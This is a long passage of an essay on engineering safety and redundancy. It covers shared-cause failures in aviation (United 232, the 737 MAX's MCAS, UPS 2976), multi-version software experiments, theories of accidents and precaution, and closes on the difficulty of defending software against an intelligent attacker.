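When a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third channel lowers the risk of total failure by less than 1 percent. Cutting that fraction, which engineers call the beta factor, to a hundredth would lower the risk with two channels to about 1 in 91,000, so a designer with money for one improvement should usually spend it on separating the channels. Joint failures are too rare for anyone to measure the beta factor well, so analysts often take it from checklists or general experience, even though the calculated risk depends almost entirely on it.

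Maintenance can make independent equipment fail together. In May 1983, mechanics fitted parts to all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 without the rubber seals that kept the oil in. On the way from Miami to Nassau, the crew shut down one engine because of low oil pressure and turned back. The other two engines then stopped. The crew restarted the first engine and landed in Miami, and everyone survived.

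Three sensors have an advantage over two because a computer can follow the majority when one disagrees, but this also depends on the sensors failing independently. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people aboard. Ground staff had rinsed the airplane with water, and some of it froze in flight inside two of the three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Those two sensors agreed, so the computers rejected the third, which was working. The pilots were deliberately slowing the airplane to test its protection against stalling, but the false readings kept that protection from working.

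Every spare is one more part that can fail, so an airplane with three engines has more engine failures than an airplane with one. Spares are still worth adding as long as a failing part doesn't damage its neighbours. To check this, aircraft engineers go through a design compartment by compartment and ask what each piece of equipment could do to whatever is next to it. For events such as a burst tyre, they also trace everything the debris could hit.

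### United 232

On July 19, 1989, United Flight 232, a DC-10, was cruising over Iowa when the fan disk of its tail engine burst. The disk was a titanium wheel weighing about 170 kilograms, and a fatigue crack had been growing in it for years.

The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems, each with its own fluid and pumps, and could fly on any one of them. If all three failed, pilots could not move the control surfaces by hand. The manufacturer, the FAA and the airline thought a triple failure so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. But the pipes of all three systems ran through the tail, and debris from one engine damaged all three, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, a review of the accident's lessons.

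The crew steered with the two wing engines, adding thrust on one side to turn and on both to raise the nose. An off-duty DC-10 instructor who happened to be aboard worked the throttles. After 44 minutes they reached the airport at Sioux City, where the airplane hit the runway too fast and broke up. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* reports 111 deaths among the 296 people aboard. This excludes one person who died 31 days after the crash, because the official count covers only deaths within 30 days.

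The NTSB's accident report, *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), mainly blamed United's inspections, which had missed the crack. James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, argues that this gets the cause wrong, because an engine failure should not have led to the loss of all three hydraulic systems. He traces the crash to the FAA's approach to certification. The regulation he cites required that no single engine failure endanger the airplane, but it let manufacturers disregard structural failures that were extremely remote. Albright's explanation is more useful to a designer, because inspectors will sometimes miss a crack, and a better layout would have protected the airplane whatever made the disk burst.

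There had also been a warning in 1985, when a pressure bulkhead at the back of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 burst and the damage drained all four of the plane's hydraulic systems. The crash killed 520 people. The bulkhead and the fan disk were alike only in being near the place where the hydraulic pipes came together.

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, proposed a change within two months of the Sioux City crash, and that the NTSB's chairman called for it to be mandatory. A sensor in one hydraulic system would detect low fluid, and a valve would then cut off the pipes to the tail. Even if the tail were wrecked, enough fluid would stay in the rest of the system to move some of the controls. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that the FAA had proposed ordering modifications to every DC-10 so that crews could "safely fly and land the airplane" after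 such damage.

Under FAA guidance from 1997, manufacturers of newer designs should assume that a bursting engine disk throws out a third of itself with enough energy to cut through anything in its path. They should separate vital pipes and wires so that, on average, no more than 1 in 20 such fragments would cause a catastrophe. This standard is weaker than the ban on catastrophic single failures in section 25.1309, because no design can make an airplane completely safe from engine debris.

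NASA tried a different remedy and wrote software that steers a plane with its engines alone. NASA pilots used the software to land an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, in 1995, but airlines never adopted it. In 2003, a missile hit a DHL cargo plane leaving Baghdad and drained all three of its hydraulic systems, and the crew landed it by adjusting engine thrust. The missile was a common cause of failure for all three systems, and no estimate of pump reliability would have included it.

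### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Separating pipes protects them from debris, but copies of a program fail together however far apart the computers are, because each copy contains the same mistakes. In the 1970s, computer scientists began proposing that separate teams write different versions of the same program. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the test of this idea that Butler and Finelli later cited.

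Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working alone, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all the programs on a million more.

The programs were good by ordinary standards. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many inputs as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

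Some shared mistakes were subtle. The programs had to compare angles, and several students, without talking to each other, took the reasonable shortcut of comparing the angles' cosines instead. This is correct in pure mathematics, but the computer kept only a limited number of digits, and two angles can differ noticeably while their cosines are almost the same.

Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others. If the difficulty of an input is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it, then:

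- Chance that two versions both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Independence gives only the first term. For example, suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, and that each version has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs, but two fail together once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). Two channels with a tenth of their failures in common would fail together at the same rate, even though the only connection between these two programs is the difficulty of the problem.

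The experiment drew strong objections, especially from researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed the multiple-version method. They argued that the students had worked without the rigorous process the method requires, and that better-developed versions would have fewer faults in common. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had claimed only that independence cannot be assumed, and this seems right. One experiment with students cannot show how often professional teams make the same mistakes, but it puts the burden of proving independence on anyone who multiplies the versions' failure probabilities.

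Separate versions can still be useful despite this result. Les Hatton used the same data in 1997 to estimate that three versions with a majority vote would fail about 45 times less often than a single version. He concluded that several versions were probably a better buy than one very good one, although some of the gain would be lost if paying for three teams left less money for testing.

Aircraft makers differ in how much they vary the flight control computers within a plane. The Airbus A320 has two types, with different processors and software from different teams. Boeing's 777 runs the same program on three kinds of processor, which protects against a fault in a chip but not against a mistake in the program. Neither approach helps if the specification is wrong, because every version will be wrong in the same way.

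### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s airliner, it had to mount them farther forward and higher. When the nose pointed steeply up, the engine housings produced lift, and the control column became easier to pull when the rules require it to get harder. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

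The first version of MCAS activated only in sharp manoeuvres at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. It could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In its hazard analysis, Boeing classed mistaken activation as a major failure in normal flight and a hazardous one in extreme manoeuvres.

Both classes are below catastrophic, so the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. Boeing could therefore let MCAS rely on one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design stayed the same.

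The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, begin to correct it within about four seconds, and switch off its electric motor if the movement continued. In the simulator, Boeing's test pilots experienced only the unwanted movement. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated a sensor failure, which would also make the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and described the result as catastrophic.

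Boeing then made MCAS more powerful because flight tests in 2016 showed that the airplane also needed help at low speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect. Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabilizer's full travel in that direction, and removed the g-force condition. Removing the condition probably mattered as much as raising the limit, because it allowed a false reading from one sensor to trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, where the g-force would have been too low to trigger the original version.

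Boeing reviewed the new version and kept the same hazard class without repeating the simulator tests at low speed. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety assessment Boeing gave the FAA still listed the limit as 0.6 degrees. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

With a faulty sensor, the sequence went like this:

1. The sensor reports that the nose is much too high.
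2. MCAS moves the stabilizer for up to about nine seconds, which pushes the nose down.
3. The pilot presses a switch on the control column to move the stabilizer back, and MCAS stops.
4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS starts again, because the sensor still gives the same reading.
5. If the pilot's corrections are smaller than the movements MCAS makes, the stabilizer ends up further out of place each time, until pulling on the column can no longer raise the nose.

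The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, so repeated activations could move the stabilizer all the way.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor caused the MCAS software to push the nose down on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit. The crew switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely, but they did not report everything that had happened, and mechanics did not discover that a replacement sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The next morning, another crew took off in the same airplane. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The airplane dived into the sea, killing 189 people.

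The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. Its analysts estimated that, without a software change, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight just after takeoff. The crew switched off the stabilizer's motor, but the airplane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer's wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS activated again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total from the two crashes to 346.

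Regulators grounded the MAX, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. The new software compares both sensors and turns MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, which Boeing could have done from the start. MCAS also now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and never so strongly that a pilot can't overcome it with the column. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but it is enough to show when to turn MCAS off. Although the airplane as a whole has no safe state in flight, turning MCAS off is safe because pilots can fly well without it in ordinary conditions.

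### UPS flight 2976

On November 4, 2025, UPS 2976, an MD-11 cargo plane, lost its left engine as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The plane flew for 22 seconds and never got more than 9 metres off the ground. In *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) said the crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later.

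An MD-11's engine hangs from a structure called a pylon. Two lugs (thick metal plates with a hole through each) attach the back of the pylon to the wing. If one lug broke, the other was supposed to carry the load. Engineers also believed that mechanics would easily find the broken lug, according to FAA adviser Melanie Violette, quoted in Carrier Management (2026).

But the two lugs shared a bearing. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes cracks that started all the way around a groove inside the bearing's outer ring and grew until the ring split in two. A broken ring can change how the load reaches the lugs. Fatigue cracks formed in both lugs, and both broke. One lug could protect against a random defect in the other, but a broken bearing could damage both.

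Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's manufacturer in 1997, had known since 2002 that the rings could break. In the first case, the forward lug had bent. In September 2007 a mechanic found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an airplane that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety board ruled that this was "not a safety issue" because a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail. Violette testified that news of the cracked lug had not reached the process Boeing and the FAA used to review such problems, and that it might well have changed the decision. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives the fullest account.

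Boeing responded to the broken rings by designing a bearing without the groove. In a 2008 letter to airlines, updated in 2011, it recommended the new bearing and described how to check whether pieces of a broken ring were sticking out. But it did not mention damage to the lugs in either version, and in 2011 it said that a broken bearing would not endanger flight. Airlines could still install the old type. A 1980 bulletin had called the same kind of failure a "safety of flight condition", according to Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

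UPS never required the new check. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) gives the company's explanation that Boeing had said the problem did not threaten safety and existing inspections were sufficient, and had never added the check to the approved maintenance schedule. This defence is partly fair. UPS could have been more careful, but it didn't know that broken bearings had damaged lugs on other airplanes.

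The judgement then affected the decision about when airlines had to inspect the lugs in detail. Boeing asked the FAA in 2014 or 2015 (accounts differ) to allow a longer wait, and the limit rose from 19,900 flights to 29,260. Newsday (2026) reports that the FAA approved the change after a month without asking for more information, and that Boeing's request did not seem to take account of seven bearing failures on other airplanes. The airplane that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so the original schedule would have required a detailed inspection 1,143 flights earlier.

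That inspection might or might not have found a crack. Even the original limit was too high for the bearings. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* lists five bearing failures from 2002 to 2009, which occurred after 6,058 to 13,650 flights. The average was about 9,600 flights, less than half the original limit.

Nobody had a complete list of the failures at the time. The NTSB eventually found ten. Airlines had reported seven of those to Boeing and four to the FAA. After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken rings on three, so the problem was much more common than the reports suggested.

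More inspection has its own risks, because mechanics have to remove the engine to see the bearing properly. In 1979, an engine fell off an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. Investigators found that workers had earlier removed the engine and damaged its mount while using a forklift to put it back.

Boeing and the FAA have acknowledged that they misunderstood the danger. The FAA let the MD-11 fly again in May 2026, with new bearings every 4,000 flights, an interval well short of the earliest known failure. UPS has retired its fleet, but FedEx is flying the airplane again. The NTSB has not published its final report or given a probable cause. In closing remarks at its May hearing, the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to finish by May 2027.

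### What happens next if this fails

Boeing knew that an angle-of-attack sensor could fail and that a bearing could break, but in both cases it misjudged what would happen next. It expected pilots to correct the stabilizer and the second lug to hold.

The mistake behind United 232 was different. Engineers knew that a DC-10 without hydraulics would probably crash, so they provided three systems, but they misjudged how easily one event could disable all three. Underestimating the harm is in some ways worse, because aviation's rules are strictest for failures that an analyst has already classed as catastrophic. Once Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as major or hazardous, a single sensor was acceptable. The MD-11's original analysis listed the lugs as principal structural elements, parts whose failure could destroy the airplane, but did not list the bearing. An FAA witness quoted in AVweb's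 *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* now thinks the bearing should have been listed too, because a broken bearing can weaken the lugs.

An analyst can also stop looking for failures too soon. According to Godlewski's *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component*, Boeing officials testified that the MD-11's designers had not considered a pylon separating completely from the wing. Their requirements dealt with emergency landings, when the main worry was spilled fuel. An MD-11 has three engines and can climb on two, so the loss of thrust alone should not have brought down the UPS airplane. The NTSB is still studying why it could not climb.

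Engineers can test what happens after a part fails more easily than they can confirm that a failure has a one-in-a-billion probability. Boeing could have simulated a false sensor reading, with all the resulting warnings, in about an afternoon. Testing a pylon with a broken bearing would cost much more, and manufacturers can't run such a test for every reported defect. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, according to Aviation Week, and only 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action.

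An easier rule is to reopen an analysis whenever an event contradicts it. The cracked lug in 2007 was direct evidence that a broken bearing could damage the joint. On the Lion Air flight of October 28, 2018, the crew took several minutes to do what Boeing had expected pilots to do in seconds. Engineers also need to know why a failure was classified as it was, or they can't tell when an event contradicts the classification. Boeing no longer has the analysis of the 2002 bearing failure, so its witnesses could not explain to the NTSB how the company had reached its decision. Boeing is now checking its other airplanes for similar joints.

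## Foresight, accidents and the cost of pessimism

Despite such missed warnings, flying has become much safer. MIT News' *Study* describes how Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated a passenger's chance of dying each time they board an airliner, including deaths from deliberate attacks:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
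| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reports 78 deaths per billion passengers for 2025, or about 1 in 12.8 million. Scheduled flights had four fatal accidents, down from ten in 2024, but one of them, the crash of an Air India Boeing 787, killed 260 people.

Because a single crash can change a year's total so much, averages over several years are more informative. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leave the Air India crash out of their 2025 figures because nobody has yet classified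 its cause. Boeing therefore lists 67 deaths aboard jets that year, while IATA counts 394 aboard commercial airplanes of all kinds.

Nobody has worked out how much each improvement contributed. Airbus credits technology. Per flight, jets with navigation displays and terrain warnings have had 87 percent fewer fatal crashes into ground the crew didn't see coming than the previous generation. But Airbus sells new airplanes, and training and regulation improved over the same years. Equipment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the least safe group of countries as in the safest.

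### How aviation learns

Under an international treaty, the country where an airplane crashes normally investigates. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that investigators look for ways to prevent another accident and do not assign blame or liability. In the United States, the NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator, but it can only recommend changes. The FAA decides whether to turn its recommendations into airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to inspect or modify an airplane.

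Many countries fall short of this model. According to IATA, investigators completed reports as the treaty requires for only 63 percent of accidents from 2019 to 2023, and for only 19 percent of those in Africa. In March 2026 ICAO strengthened its rules on conflicts of interest, because some governments had stopped investigations or handed them to other bodies. The changes apply from November 2028.

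People can learn the same lessons from near misses, without the deaths, if they hear about them. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

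The FAA responded by paying for a confidential reporting system, which opened in April 1976. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to run it because pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. Under the terms in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, someone who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within 10 days will not be fined or lose their licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes the names and destroys the original reports.

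The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. Its reports helped shape the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often a mistake happens.

Collecting warnings does no good if nobody acts on them. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airplanes near Washington's Reagan airport came within about 460 metres horizontally and 60 metres vertically of each other 85 times. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the FAA for not analysing the data properly or acting on warnings from local controllers.

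The NTSB later found 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Ryan, *NTSB*, 2026). One dispute concerned ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft. Lawmakers agreed in November 2026 to require it but were still negotiating over military aircraft (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026).

### A rule after a crash and a rule before one

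Within weeks of the TWA crash, the FAA ordered airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, which the engineer Don Bateman had already developed in the late 1960s. These use a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, and sound an alarm if the ground is approaching too fast.

The FAA restricted flights near 5G phone masts before interference had caused a crash. In December 2021, American phone companies were about to start using frequencies close to those of radio altimeters. The FAA feared that their signals could produce false height readings, so it banned some low-visibility landings where interference was possible. False readings had already contributed to a fatal crash in 2009, when a faulty altimeter caused the automatic throttle of a Turkish Airlines 737 to cut power on the approach to Amsterdam, and nine people died.

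The precaution was expensive. Phone companies, which had bid about $81 billion for the frequencies, delayed their launch and limited their signals near airports, and airlines had to fit filters or new altimeters. The companies pointed out that other countries used similar frequencies without accidents. No crash followed in the United States either, but that would be true whether the precaution worked or was never needed. This makes a rule based on foresight harder to defend than one that follows a disaster.

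### Learning by failure

The civil engineer Henry Petroski argued in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) that engineering advances through failure. He treated each design as a hypothesis that the structure will stand. A collapse disproves it, but a bridge that stands may be safe for reasons its designers don't understand. After a long run of success, designers make bridges longer, lighter and cheaper, and forget the assumptions that kept the early ones safe. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits this account well.

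Petroski also drew on work by Sibly and Walker, who noticed in 1977 that major bridge failures had come about 30 years apart since 1847. He suggested that another was due around 2000. In June 2000, London's new Millennium Bridge swayed so much under its first crowds that its owners closed it after two days. This is weak evidence for a 30-year cycle, since the pattern leaves out many collapses and the Millennium Bridge did not fall. But Petroski's explanation of why margins shrink does not depend on the cycle, and he wanted engineers to study old disasters rather than wait for new ones.

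In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticised the demand that people prove in advance that a thing is safe before they try it. He argued that safety and danger often come together. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the day, so a society that bans jogging loses that protection.

Wildavsky's alternative was resilience, the ability to cope with trouble after it appears. Most predicted dangers never arrive, and money spent on them is not available for dangers nobody predicted. Wealth and general knowledge help with almost any danger. He accepted that anticipation makes sense for dangers that people understand well, and objected mainly to guarding against speculative ones.

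Aviation's early history supports him. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that the Wright brothers accepted more risk than people tolerate in flying today, and that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation. However, the Wrights were mostly risking their own lives. Trial and error is harder to justify when it endangers people who did not agree to the risk, and Edward Teller's reactor committee had ruled it out for a nuclear plant near a city.

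### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that either foresight or experience could make every system safe. He wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying Three Mile Island, where a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open in March 1979. A control room light showed the electrical signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, so the operators thought the valve had closed. Another misleading reading convinced them that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

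Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It was complex, meaning its parts could affect one another in ways the operators could neither expect nor see. It was also tightly coupled, meaning each event quickly led to the next and left little time to think. A university is complex too, but when its timetable goes wrong, there is time to fix it. In a system with both properties, Perrow argued, small failures will eventually combine into an accident, whatever the designers and operators do. He called such accidents normal because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity. He wanted to abandon nuclear power but not air travel, although he considered airplanes complex and tightly coupled too.

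Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, looked instead at organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They found that on aircraft carriers even a junior sailor could stop a landing, and that in busy moments decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. In a story often told about these ships, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine might suck it in. The commander diverted all airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the seaman the next day.

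Nancy Leveson and three co-authors argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that both sides miss something. They agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk, but point out that engineers choose how much of each to build in. They also question how far the lessons from the carriers apply elsewhere.

Three Mile Island strongly supports Leveson's side because the accident was foreseeable. As with TWA 514, a similar incident had come first. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote memos urging clearer instructions, but nobody sent the warning to Three Mile Island.

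Scott Sagan found better evidence for Perrow's theory in the history of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The danger arose only because of the alarm, which was itself a safety device.

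Perrow's claim that an accident will come eventually is almost impossible to refute, because no period without one is long enough to disprove it. Accident rates are easier to check. Flying is about 39 times safer per boarding than it was around 1970, so design and organisation can evidently make even the kind of system he worried about much safer. For nuclear weapons, though, even a low accident rate may be too high.

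### Challenger and the damage that came to seem normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had burned through.

The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. When engineers found erosion on one after the shuttle's second flight in 1981, they ran tests and calculations and concluded that the ring could lose much more material and still seal. Later flights came back with worse damage, but the shuttle landed safely each time, and the engineers and managers kept finding reasons to accept a little more.

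The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, documented the damage and made decisions that each looked reasonable in light of the one before. By 1986, damage that would have alarmed the original designers had become routine. Her findings contradicted the common assumption that the managers had broken the rules and knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

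The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, attacked the reasoning behind those decisions. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because one ring had eroded only a third of the way through. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beams were never meant to crack. If a truck crosses and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because something is happening that the designers did not understand.

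The 24 earlier flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. At 95 percent confidence, 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent per flight, so they could not confirm NASA management's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA's managers found their evidence unconvincing, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers had shown mainly the flights with damage, which included a fairly warm one. The pattern was much clearer in the full record of 23 flights from which NASA had recovered boosters. The rings were damaged in all four launches with joints colder than 18°C, but in only three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. That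 figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 18°C cutoff was chosen after seeing the data, but the forecast for the launch was far colder than any earlier flight in the record.

Vaughan's account explains the years of accepted damage better than it explains that night, when people who knew the joint well objected. It gained support in 2003, when foam from the fuel tank broke the wing of the shuttle Columbia, killing another seven astronauts. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem.

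### The risks of the precaution itself

Challenger makes a strong case for pessimism, but pessimism can also kill people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that vivid worst cases lead people to neglect probability. He cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) in which people largely ignored the odds when they feared a painful electric shock, but not when they stood to lose money. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18.

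Sunstein's other objection is that precautions create risks of their own. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm would also forbid most safety measures. Child seats on airplanes are an example. U.S. airlines let children under two sit on an adult's lap. After an infant died in the crash of United 232, the NTSB urged the FAA to require separate seats. The FAA refused because parents would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

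Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) estimated that requiring safety seats for young children on planes would prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year in air crashes. If more than 5 to 10 percent of the families affected switched to driving, the extra road deaths would cancel the benefit. This is a problem with requiring the seat for everyone, but a parent who can afford one should still buy it.

Sunstein still supports worst-case planning when the possible harm is catastrophic, nobody can estimate its probability, and the precaution neither costs too much nor creates comparable dangers. The case for making the Fukushima plant's buildings watertight is similar.

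### How much safety rules raised the cost of nuclear power

Nuclear power is the most expensive alleged example of excessive caution. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening regulation had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of an American plant. He calculated that during the 1970s the rules increased the steel in a plant by 41 percent and the concrete by 27 percent. These increases alone cannot explain a fourfold rise in cost, so most of Cohen's case depends on redesign and delay. Regulators sometimes changed the rules during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans.

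Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared nuclear construction costs in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much less in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell. This suggests that nuclear power does not have to become more expensive as it becomes safer. Critics including the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey questioned the Korean figures and objected that the comparison left out interest, which accounts for much of the cost of delays.

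Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs of American plants. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers on recent projects were also far less productive than the industry had expected. Safety rules may have caused some of the extra supervision and slow work, so the dispute is hard to settle. The evidence supports a substantial effect from regulation but does not establish that regulation was the main cause.

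A full accounting of strict reactor rules also has to include what people used instead of nuclear power. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that air pollution and accidents from coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. If strict rules led a country to build coal plants instead of reactors, the rules probably caused deaths. But a cheaper reactor with a weaker containment would not have had the same safety record.

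### When the first failure is survivable

Trial and error works only if the first failure is small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. Aviation usually meets both conditions. A crash is terrible for the people involved, but it leaves the rest of the fleet intact, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and the flight recorders. With nearly 39 million flights a year and one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, they have about seven a year to study. Commercial nuclear plants have had three severe accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and two of them forced mass evacuations. Reactor designers cannot learn from accidents at aviation's pace, and doing so would require an unacceptable number of them.

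Surviving a failure is not enough if people draw the wrong lesson from it. Before the Challenger accident, every shuttle that flew with eroded O-rings landed safely, and NASA took those landings as reassurance.

Engineers can often make the first failure smaller. They test a model of a bridge in a wind tunnel, or run a new engine on a test stand before they mount it on a wing. At Three Mile Island, half the core melted, but the containment held and very little radiation escaped. Within a year, American nuclear companies had set up an institute to share reports of near misses. The companies could learn from the accident because earlier engineers had assumed that a core might melt and had built a containment strong enough to hold it.

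## Designing software against an intelligent attacker

When an airplane crashes, the rest of the fleet usually keeps flying safely while investigators look for the fault. Makers of widely used software have less time to find and fix a flaw. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007) points out in a draft textbook that devising an attack can take expensive expertise, but virtually anyone can launch it once somebody has packaged it. Every machine running the same program may then fail in the same week.

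### Failures that somebody looks for

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses some arithmetic in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to show how little a low probability means once somebody is looking for the failure. Suppose that a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which is 8,000 bits, and that a vast number of inputs make it misbehave:

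- Possible inputs: 2<sup>8,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>2,400</sup>
- Inputs that cause misbehaviour: 10<sup>100</sup>
- Chance that a random input causes misbehaviour: 10<sup>100</sup> ÷ 10<sup>2,400</sup> = 10<sup>−2,300</sup>

At a billion random inputs a second, the first failure would take about 10<sup>2,291</sup> seconds on average to appear. The universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old, so random testing will never find the problem. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input in an afternoon.

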